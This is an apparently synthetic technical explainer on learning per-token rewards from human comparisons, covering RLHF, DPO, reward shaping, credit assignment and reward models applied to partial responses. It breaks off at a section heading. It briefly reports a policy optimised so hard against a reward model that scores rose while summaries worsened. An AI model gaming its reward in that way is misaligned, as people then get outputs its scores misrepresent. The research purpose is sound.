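# Learning per-token rewards from human preferences: methods and sample complexity

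## How language models are trained from human comparisons

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and at every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. The model becomes good at continuing documents but, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, that training does not aim to make it follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on written examples of good answers. A further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgements of which of two responses is better.

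For example, a labeller might read the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and two responses, "The capital is Canberra." and "The capital is Sydney.", and mark the first as better. The prompt, the two responses and the label make one comparison. If each word, the full stop and an invisible end marker count as one token each, both responses have six tokens. They differ only in the fourth token, but the label applies to the whole response.

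*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the approach on Atari games and simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. In some domains people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the researchers tried to ask for as few as possible. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Developers now often train on mathematics and code without human comparisons, because a program can check the answer. For tasks that need human judgement, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still describes the standard pipeline as the same two steps of fitting a reward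 model and then training the policy on it.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, the total reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links that number to the labels:

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^1) - r(x,y^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the Canberra response has a total reward of 2 and the Sydney response 0, a labeller prefers Canberra with probability $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88. Rewards of 102 and 100 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

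Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing its parameters $\phi$ so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. Writing $y^w$ for the preferred response and $y^l$ for the other, they minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^l)\big)\big].$$

The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement is more likely when two responses have similar rewards, and labellers almost never disagree when one response is far better. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward.

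For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and one ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, so they provide less information than 36 from unrelated prompts, which matters for any guarantee that assumes independent data. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch. More labels do improve the reward model, but slowly. In the summarisation work, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised the model's accuracy by about 1.1%.

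### Training the policy

In the second stage the policy $\pi$ writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. A penalty discourages it from moving far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on examples. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi}(x,y) \big].$$

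Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\ell_{\pi}(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference policy. The average of $\ell_{\pi}$ over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The penalty preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was fitted on. The second purpose is more important. In the summarisation experiments, light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, according to labellers. With heavier optimisation, the summaries got worse while their predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

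The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO expects a reward at every step, and the reward model supplies one number per response. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write out what open-source implementations do about this. For a response of $T$ tokens, let $y_{<t}$ be the tokens before position $t$, and let $s_t$ be the prompt followed by those tokens. The reward at position $t$ is

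$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} & \text{if } t < T,\\[3ex] r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

Each token receives its own share of the penalty, but only the last token receives the learned score. In the Canberra response, the end marker receives the score of 2, while the word "Canberra" receives only a penalty term.

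### Which token earned the reward

The credit assignment problem is working out which actions produced a delayed reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as an open research question for language models trained on a single final reward.

If the policy in the example writes each of the two responses half the time, the average score is 1. Ignoring the penalty, REINFORCE, an old and simple algorithm, multiplies the update for every token in a response by that response's score minus the average. All six tokens of the Canberra response get +1 and all six tokens of the Sydney response get −1. The first response makes the shared words "The capital is" more likely and the second makes them less likely, so these updates cancel over many responses. The updates to "Canberra" and "Sydney" don't cancel, so credit is right on average, but only after the policy has generated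 enough responses for the noise to average out.

PPO tries to credit the right tokens faster by using a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial response. A token's advantage is how much higher or lower the expected final reward is after that token than after the policy's average choice at that point. With a perfect value function, the prediction after "The capital is" would be 1. It would rise to 2 after "Canberra" and fall to 0 after "Sydney". Those two words would have advantages of +1 and −1, and every other token, including the end marker where the score arrives, would have an advantage of zero. Correct credit is therefore possible even when the reward comes only on the last token, but it depends entirely on the value function.

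That function is hard to learn. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, point out that it has to capture both what makes a response good and how the policy will continue from any given point. The training data help little, because the standard method gives every position in a response the same target, the final reward. The paper gives the example of a response that makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer. An algorithm that uses only the outcome reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

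Credit assignment is harder for longer responses. According to Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a typical response in early RLHF was about 500 tokens long, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on competition mathematics. Zhang also observes that giving every token the same credit, though crude, works for shorter responses. This is a reason for some caution about per-token rewards in ordinary chat, where human comparisons are most common and responses are comparatively short.

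### One action or many

There are two ways to describe text generation mathematically. In the token-level decision process, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The next state is simply the old state with that token attached, so nothing about the transition is random or unknown. The process stops at the end marker or at a length limit. Each token in its context can then have a reward of its own, $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the sums:

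$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t} r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_{t} r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right).$$

Christiano and colleagues already used this form in 2017, summing rewards over the steps of a video clip.

The other description treats the whole response as a single action. The policy sees a prompt, picks a response, and receives one reward. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{28}$ possible responses of just six tokens. The standard pipeline mixes the two descriptions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) notes the oddity that developers fit the reward as in a bandit problem and then run PPO, with its value function, token by token.

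Treating the problem token by token does not add information to the comparisons. Because the transitions are known and deterministic, the token-level problem is statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, as Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) remark in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Reducing the amount of data needed therefore requires something else, such as an assumption about the form of the per-token reward or feedback on individual tokens. Comparisons alone do not provide that feedback. For example, a reward of 2 on "Canberra" and zero on the other tokens gives the same preference probability, 0.88, as a reward of one third on each of the six tokens.

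### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the penalised objective above, whose best policy $\pi^*$ has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward, with $\ell$ as in the penalty, gives

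$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The last term would be very expensive to compute, but both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y^w) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y^l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

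Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the Canberra response and halved that of the Sydney response. The difference inside $\sigma$ is then about 0.14, so the policy implies only a 53% probability that the Canberra response is preferred, and further training on this pair would increase the difference.

DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons and generates no responses during training. Wang and colleagues note that its gradient weights every token in a response equally. But the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the trained policy still gives a log-ratio reward for each token. Several later methods use this as a per-token reward.

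### What sample complexity counts

Sample complexity is the number of data points a method needs to reach a given accuracy. In the usual formulation, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) set out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the method must return, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\varepsilon$. For language models the reward is often net of the $\beta$ penalty. The phrase "data points" can refer to any of these:

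- Human comparisons. One comparison is one label, such as the judgement that the Canberra response beats the Sydney one.
- Responses generated during training. Each time the policy answers the question about Australia, the count goes up by one, whether or not anyone scores the answer.
- Queries to a reward source. One query is one request for a score, whether to a reward model, an answer-checking program or a person.

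InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts with human rankings of the responses, while its PPO stage used 31,000 prompts without labels. Generating more responses in the PPO stage takes computing power but none of the labellers' time.

Theorists often count human labels separately from the samples a model generates. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one bound on the number of trajectory pairs the learner collects (for language models, pairs of responses) and another on the number of human labels. The bound on labels depends only on how complex the reward function is. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), the algorithms request a label only when the predicted preference between two trajectories is uncertain. Foster and colleagues count reward queries separately from samples drawn from the model.

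A single paper can use "sample complexity" in more than one sense. Zhong and colleagues prove one result about how many responses, with their reward signals, are needed to find the best response, and another about how the error shrinks with the size of a fixed set of comparisons. Needing fewer samples of one kind does not necessarily mean needing fewer of another. For example, per-token rewards learned from existing comparisons may let PPO learn from fewer generated responses, while the number of comparisons stays the same.

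Most guarantees also rest on conditions about the data and the models. One is coverage, or how well the collected responses represent what a good policy would write. If labellers had only compared answers naming Sydney and Melbourne as Australia's capital, a learner would have little basis for scoring "Canberra", however many labels it had. Theorists measure coverage per step or per whole response, and the choice can change a bound considerably.

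Pessimism is a method for learning from data that cover some behaviours poorly. The learner lowers its estimate of the reward wherever data are sparse, so that the policy does not shift toward behaviour whose reward was overestimated. Chi and colleagues explain that the data then need to cover only what the target policy would do, rather than every possible behaviour.

Realisability is the assumption that the true reward, or the best policy, lies in the class of models being fitted. It fails, for instance, if the reward model's output can depend only on the length of a response. Both answers about Australia have six tokens, so such a model would give the right one and the wrong one the same reward, however many comparisons it was trained on.

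## What comparisons of whole responses reveal about single tokens

Suppose labellers compared every pair of responses to the question about Australia's capital so many times that, for each pair, the share of votes for the first response converged to the true preference probability $p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response's total reward then exceeds the second's by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The data would determine only these differences for that prompt. More labels make the estimated differences more precise, but they cannot show how a response's total reward is divided among its tokens.

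Even the size of the differences in total reward can be inferred only because labellers are inconsistent. If they always chose the response with the higher total, comparisons would show the order of the responses but not the gaps between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the information about these gaps depends heavily on the exact form of noise the model assumes.

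### Rewards with the same totals

Potential-based shaping changes per-token rewards without affecting any comparison of whole responses. It starts from a potential $\Phi$, which can be any function that gives a number to each state and zero to each finished response. The new reward is

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The added terms cancel in pairs when summed over a response, leaving only $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt $x$. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this potential-based shaping in 1999. In *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave compare it to a conservative force in physics, for which the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route.

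For text, the converse also holds: any two per-token rewards with the same totals differ by shaping. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two such rewards, or more generally two rewards whose totals differ by a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt, and let $d = r' - r$. A state contains every token that led to it, so it has exactly one history, and the following definition makes sense:

$$\Phi(s_t) = \sum_{i<t} d(s_i,a_i) - c(x).$$

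Adding the next token changes $\Phi$ by $d(s_t,a_t)$, so $r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. For a finished response the $d$ terms sum to $c(x)$, so $\Phi$ is zero there, as the definition of a potential requires, and the proof is complete. In a maze, where several routes lead to the same square, we would first have to show that the sum does not depend on the route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that two rewards give equal totals on all trajectories from a starting state if and only if they differ by shaping with zero potential at that state.

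Two rewards related in this way also have the same best policy. Switching from one to the other changes every policy's expected total on a prompt by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The $\beta$ penalty does not depend on the reward, so the result holds with the penalty too.

The standard pipeline uses the member of this family that puts the whole score on the last token. The family is very large because the potential of each unfinished response can be chosen freely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of six tokens, a single prompt has more than $10^{23}$ undetermined potentials.

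Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for sequential decisions in general. Even with unlimited data, comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to shaping, and they leave the reward for steps that can never occur undetermined. Their idealised data include comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, so the potential must be the same at every starting point. Language model data compare two responses to the same prompt, so the potential at the start can differ from prompt to prompt.

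Skalse and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity remains when the learner sees the exact numerical reward of every complete trajectory, because shaping can still change how that reward is divided among steps. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same limit for learning a reward from an expert's behaviour, apart from changes on steps the expert never takes. Comparisons of fragments would remove the ambiguity if people judge fragments by the sum of the rewards in them. But the theorem for fragments requires very flexible comparisons, including comparisons of single steps with empty trajectories. For text, a labeller would have to say how much better the word "Canberra" is, in its context, than no word at all.

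A learner that fully optimises the total reward reaches the same policy from any reward function in the family, but a program that acts on each token's reward as it arrives may behave very differently depending on which one it uses.

### The log-ratio reward is an advantage

The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues rederive DPO in the token-level decision process, which shows what the log-ratio reward of a single token means.

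Take any per-token reward $r$. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward, net of the penalty, that a policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, with $V^* = 0$ for finished responses. By the Bellman equation, choosing token $a$ in state $s$ is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state $s'$ that it leads to, or $r(s,a) + V^*(s')$. The best policy then has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, but for one token at a time:

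$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the original reward, shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. Its sum over a response is the total reward minus $V^*(x)$. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, $V^*(x)$ cancels, like the prompt-only term in the original derivation, and the ordinary DPO loss remains.

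The log-ratio reward is therefore an advantage. It measures how much the token improves on the value of the position before it, counting everything that follows, and it isn't the token's own reward. A token with no reward of its own gets a positive log-ratio reward if it opens the way to good endings. A token with a large reward of its own gets roughly zero if the likely alternatives were just as good. (The match with the textbook advantage is not perfect. Because of the penalty, $V^*(s)$ is a kind of soft average over tokens, and log-ratio rewards do not average to zero under the best policy.)

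Per-token rewards that add up to the same total for every response have the same best policy, and therefore the same log-ratio reward. For example, one labeller might be pleased by the word "Canberra", and another only once the sentence is complete and correct. If their totals agree for every response, a perfectly trained DPO policy gives the same log-ratio rewards for both.

Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues concerns classes of rewards, where two rewards are in the same class if they differ by shaping. It also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. The theorem is this. Given a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a parameter $\beta > 0$, every reward class consistent with the Plackett–Luce (and Bradley–Terry) model of summed token rewards can be represented, in the token-level decision process with $V^* = 0$ at all terminal states,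 by a reward of the form

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s).$$

The theorem means that DPO loses nothing by writing rewards this way, provided that both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end. It guarantees only that DPO can find one representative of the class, which may not be the reward each labeller had in mind for each token. Rafailov and colleagues observe that any language model, good or bad, is optimal for some per-token reward, so the form of the reward is not evidence that training has worked. How close the learned advantage comes to the true one depends on the training data.

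Still, this representative is useful. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that Ng, Harada and Russell had already singled out $V^*$ as an especially good potential. Once the reward includes it, the value of every state is zero, and the immediate reward contains all the information needed to act well. This makes it attractive to give log-ratio rewards to PPO, as several algorithms do.

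### A two-token example

In an example with one prompt and a vocabulary of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, every response is two tokens long, the reference policy gives each token probability one half, and $\beta$ is 1. The total rewards are $\ln 6$ for $aa$, $\ln 2$ for $ab$, and 0 for $ba$ and $bb$. The best policy weights the four responses by the exponentials of their rewards, 6, 2, 1 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

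This policy starts with $a$ 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference policy, so the log-ratio reward of a first $a$ is $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470$. The reward of a first $b$ is $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.916$. After $a$, the policy chooses $a$ with probability 0.75 and $b$ with probability 0.25, so their rewards are 0.405 and −0.693. After $b$, it chooses each token with probability 0.5, so both rewards are 0.

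The table compares these values with the rewards of the standard pipeline, which puts the whole reward on the last token. The last row adds 5 to the log-ratio reward of $b$ when it is the first token and subtracts 5 from the reward of whichever token follows it.

| Per-token reward | First $a$ | First $b$ | $a$ after $a$ | $b$ after $a$ | Either after $b$ | Total $aa$ | Total $ab$ | Total $ba$ or $bb$ |
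|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 0 | 0 | 1.792 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.792 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.223 | −0.916 |
| Log-ratio, with 5 moved | 0.470 | 4.084 | 0.405 | −0.693 | −5 | 0.875 | −0.223 | −0.916 |

In every row, $aa$ scores 1.099 higher than $ab$ (up to rounding), and $ab$ scores 0.693 higher than the other two. The log-ratio totals are all lower than the original ones by $V^*$ at the prompt, which is $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.916$. All three rewards therefore predict the same labels. No comparison of whole responses could show that the 4.084 on a first $b$ is misplaced, however many labellers make it.

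A learner that adds up the rewards over a whole response finds the same best policy from every row. But a program that always picks the token with the highest immediate reward writes $aa$, the best response, when it uses the log-ratio rewards, while with the last row it starts with $b$ and writes one of the two worst responses.

A token's log-ratio reward is relative to the alternatives in the same state, so comparing rewards from different states does not show which response is better. In the example, the token $b$ gets −0.693 after $a$ and 0 after $b$, yet $ab$ is a better response than $bb$. A negative reward also does not mean that a token is bad. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio reward under the reference policy is never positive, and is negative wherever the trained policy differs from the reference. At the first step here, the average is −0.223. Rafailov and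 colleagues use this result to explain why the probability of the *preferred* responses often falls during DPO training.

### Scores for unfinished responses

The ambiguity causes trouble when developers apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Reward-guided text generation uses a reward model to adjust the probability of each next token without changing the language model. Some versions use a reward model trained only on complete responses.

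*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is unsafe to score partial responses with a reward model trained only on full ones. Its Theorem 1 states that if a reward model is trained to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on full responses, the score it gives any partial response can be any real number. The proof treats the score of a partial response as the sum of its token rewards. Training fixes only the sums for full responses, so there are more unknown token rewards than equations. One solution gives every partial response a score of zero and the full response its whole reward. A generator guided by that model would follow the reference policy at every token except the last.

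The last row of the table has a worse effect. If the generator multiplied each token's reference probability by the exponential of the partial score, the rule Rashid and colleagues analyse, it would start with $b$ about 97% of the time. The best policy does so 20% of the time.

Their remedy is to train the reward model on partial responses as well. For each length $i$, the loss compares the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response with the first $i$ tokens of the other one, and the pair inherits the label of the full responses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores then predict how likely one beginning is to belong to the preferred response, given both beginnings. This needs no new labels, but it has costs:

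- Nobody has judged the partial responses. A good beginning with a bad ending counts as a loss, and the resulting scores depend on how the responses in the dataset happened to continue.
- The policy is not the one RLHF aims for. Rashid and colleagues prove that each token's probability is proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for responses of length $i$ and one for length $i-1$. Computing the token probabilities of a single RLHF policy exactly would mean summing over exponentially many continuations. In the two-token example, with all responses equally common in the data, the remedy would start with $a$ 76% of the time instead of 80%.
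- It takes more computation. The reward model scores ten candidates for every token, which added 4.3 times the base model's own computation with GPT2-large and 0.47 times with the much larger Llama-2-7b. The training sets of partial responses were also 1.5 to 2 times the size of the original data.

On Reddit summaries, the remedy raised the average score from a separate reward model from 1.57 to 2.36, close to PPO's 2.41. On dialogue, the difference between the remedy and the method it was meant to improve was not statistically significant.

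Real reward models mostly don't give sensible scores to partial responses. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because a neural network might score partial responses sensibly without being trained to. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models from seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Given full responses, the models picked the preferred one 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each response, they picked it 48% to 60% of the time, when guessing would score 50%.

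Some drop was inevitable because half a response contains less information. Nikulkov also trained models with two extra terms in the loss, which pull the score at each token towards the final score and towards the score at the next token. For the largest model, accuracy on first halves rose from 60% to 89%, with no loss on full responses. The first halves therefore contained most of the information, but the model had not learned to use it under standard training. Some small models gained much less. At 1.7 billion parameters, for example, accuracy rose from 52% to 58%.

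These extra terms choose one potential out of the many that fit the labels. Ideally, the score of a partial response becomes the expected final score, given how responses in the training data tend to continue. In the two-token example, if all responses were equally common, a first $a$ would score 1.24 and a first $b$ would score 0. This choice is reasonable, but the labels don't determine it. Nikulkov cautions that the score measures the expected outcome rather than the quality of the beginning itself, and that it changes with the policy that generates the rest.

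### Whether people judge by adding up rewards

So far, we have assumed that labellers judge a response by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge by regret instead, which is how far the decisions fall short of the best ones available. In their example, one short clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape is penalised and the crash that follows the first clip is not counted, but most people would prefer the second.

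The regret of a step is the negative of its advantage under the best policy. For a deterministic process, the regret of a stretch from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$V^*(s) - \Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s')\Big),$$

and the regret model puts the difference in regret into the logistic function, where the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference in total reward. In a grid-world driving-style task it would be easy to tell the two apart, because clips can start and stop anywhere. On human preferences collected in a grid world, the regret model predicted the labels better and led to better policies. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited regret-based preferences over all segments identify a reward with the right best policies, while the summed-reward model gives no such guarantee in several settings, for example when labels have no noise.

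None of this helps with comparisons of complete responses. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s)$ cancels, and both end in a finished state, where $V^*(s')$ is zero. Only the difference in total reward remains, a special case that Knox and colleagues point out. The two models therefore predict the same labels for every such comparison, and standard preference data cannot be used to tell them apart.

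The summed-reward and regret models make different predictions for unfinished responses. If the two answers about Australia are cut off after "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the true reward arrives only at the end marker, the summed-reward model predicts an even split because neither fragment has earned anything yet. The regret model predicts a preference for "Canberra". Asking people to compare fragments to resolve the ambiguity would therefore reveal each token's own reward if they add up rewards, but advantages if they judge by regret. In the second case, a learner could mistake advantages for rewards. According to Knox and colleagues (2023), this mistake does little harm under certain conditions, because using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the mistake by starting from the regret model and replacing the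 advantage with the log-probability of the policy, which turns the problem into supervised learning.

People may also judge a response as a whole. A reader might dislike an answer because its last paragraph contradicts its first, though either paragraph would be fine alone. The additive formula can still represent any such score, because a token's reward can depend on everything before it, so the whole score can be assigned to the last token. But there may be no true per-token reward to find, since the reader's judgement gives no reason to assign the penalty to one paragraph rather than the other.

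### What restrictions on the reward can add

The ambiguity is this large because the reward of every token in every context is a separate unknown. Restricting the rewards that a model can represent shrinks it, sometimes to nothing. Suppose that

$$r(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ known features of the token in its context and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights. The total reward is $\theta$ times the sum of the features over the response. Unlimited comparisons then determine $\theta$ completely if the differences in summed features, across all the pairs compared, span all $d$ dimensions. A change such as moving 5 from one token to the next is no longer possible unless the features can express it.

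Shared features let the model apply what it learns in one context to another. If a factual error lowers the reward by the same amount wherever it occurs, the model can learn that amount from comparisons in which one response has an extra error, then assign the penalty to the incorrect word in a response it has never seen. But realisability may fail, meaning that no choice of weights on the shared features gives the true rewards. For instance, if each token had a fixed reward regardless of context, $ab$ and $ba$ in the two-token example would need the same total, but their totals are $\ln 2$ and 0.

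A restriction on the reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still be false. Suppose a model has one weight for a first $a$ and another for an $a$ that follows an $a$, with all other rewards zero. The only solution is $\ln 2$ for the first weight and $\ln 3$ for the second. Suppose a second model instead has one weight for an $a$ that follows an $a$ and another for a $b$ that follows an $a$. The only solution is then $\ln 6$ for the first weight and $\ln 2$ for the second, and a first $a$ earns nothing. The two models give the first token different rewards because of what the modeller assumed, and the labels can't show which reward is correct because both models fit every comparison.

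Restricting the per-token reward to a weighted sum of $d$ features can reduce the number of comparisons needed, since estimating $d$ weights takes less data than estimating a separate number for every response. But the same weights, applied to the features summed over a response, also give a model of the total reward. The reduction therefore comes from the shared features rather than the division into tokens, although thinking about tokens may suggest which features to share.

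With neural networks, the restriction is usually implicit. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how one training step on a comparison changes the reward of other responses. In a separate reward model, the change depends on the network's internal representations, which often reflect meaning. In a model that computes the reward from a policy's probabilities, the change also depends on the specific tokens, so training can lower the reward of a response that means the same as a preferred one but uses different words.

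## Turning comparisons into per-token rewards for reinforcement learning

PPO can use a reward at every token, but comparisons of whole responses determine only the total rewards. Any method that gives PPO per-token rewards must therefore choose how to divide the total. Some researchers train a model that scores each token or phrase and fit the combined scores to the comparisons. Others take log-ratio rewards from a DPO-trained policy, or spread an ordinary reward model's score for the finished response over its tokens. None of these methods requires labellers to judge single tokens.

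### Scoring tokens and fitting the combined score

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, train a network that gives each token a score $r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$ between 0 and 1. An aggregation function $f$ combines the token scores into one score for the response:

$$e_\phi(x,y) = f\big(r_\phi(s_1,a_1),\dots,r_\phi(s_T,a_T)\big).$$

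Training adjusts $\phi$ so that these combined scores predict the preferences. With two responses and a sum for $f$, the loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For a ranking of $K$ responses, the method uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all $K$, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(y^1 \succ \dots \succ y^K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp e_\phi(x,y^k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}\exp e_\phi(x,y^i)}.$$

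Summing the scores suits a robot that should keep walking for as long as possible. A summary's quality has no such link to its length, but when every token score is positive, each extra token raises the sum, so the reward model tends to rank longer responses higher. Yang and colleagues therefore offer three alternatives. In the table, $C$ is the average length of the responses being compared, and $\eta$ is a small positive number that controls how sharp the soft maximum and minimum are. The last column shows how much a response's score changes per unit change in one token's score.

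| Aggregation | Score of the response | Influence of one token |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ | 1 |
| Average | $\frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t$ | $C/T$ |
| Soft maximum | $C\eta\log\sum_t \exp(r_t/\eta)$ | Near $C$ for the highest-scoring token, near 0 for the rest |
| Soft minimum | $-C\eta\log\sum_t \exp(-r_t/\eta)$ | Near $C$ for the lowest-scoring token, near 0 for the rest |

Suppose one response has token scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another has four tokens that each score 0.5. The second response has the higher sum (2.0 against 1.8) and the higher minimum, while the first has the higher average (0.6 against 0.5) and the higher maximum.

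The choice of function also affects which token scores the labels can change. With a sum or an average, a label moves every token score in a response equally, and the network has to learn from many responses which tokens matter. With a soft maximum, a label mainly raises the top token score of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It barely constrains the remaining scores as long as they stay below the top one. Yang and colleagues suggest a maximum for short prompts that steer a text classifier, where one key token may have more effect than several mediocre ones. If the scores were unbounded, a flexible enough network could fit the same labels with any of the four functions, so the choice is largely an assumption about what makes a response good.

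Yang and colleagues train the policy with a REINFORCE-style update and an extra term that encourages variety. The update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by that token's own score. Like the learner that failed in the two-token example, it ignores the scores of later tokens, so the result depends on which of the many equivalent per-token rewards the network happened to learn. When example responses are available, the method instead uses supervised learning and weights each token by its share of the response's total score.

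As the policy improves, it generates text unlike the reward network's training data. Yang and colleagues therefore retrain the network periodically on rankings of fresh responses. Restricting this retraining to the first half of training saved 25% to 30% of the computation without much loss in performance. In their experiments, an automatic measure of task performance ranks the responses, so new rankings are easy to obtain. With human labellers, people would have to compare new responses for each round of retraining.

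### Scoring phrases

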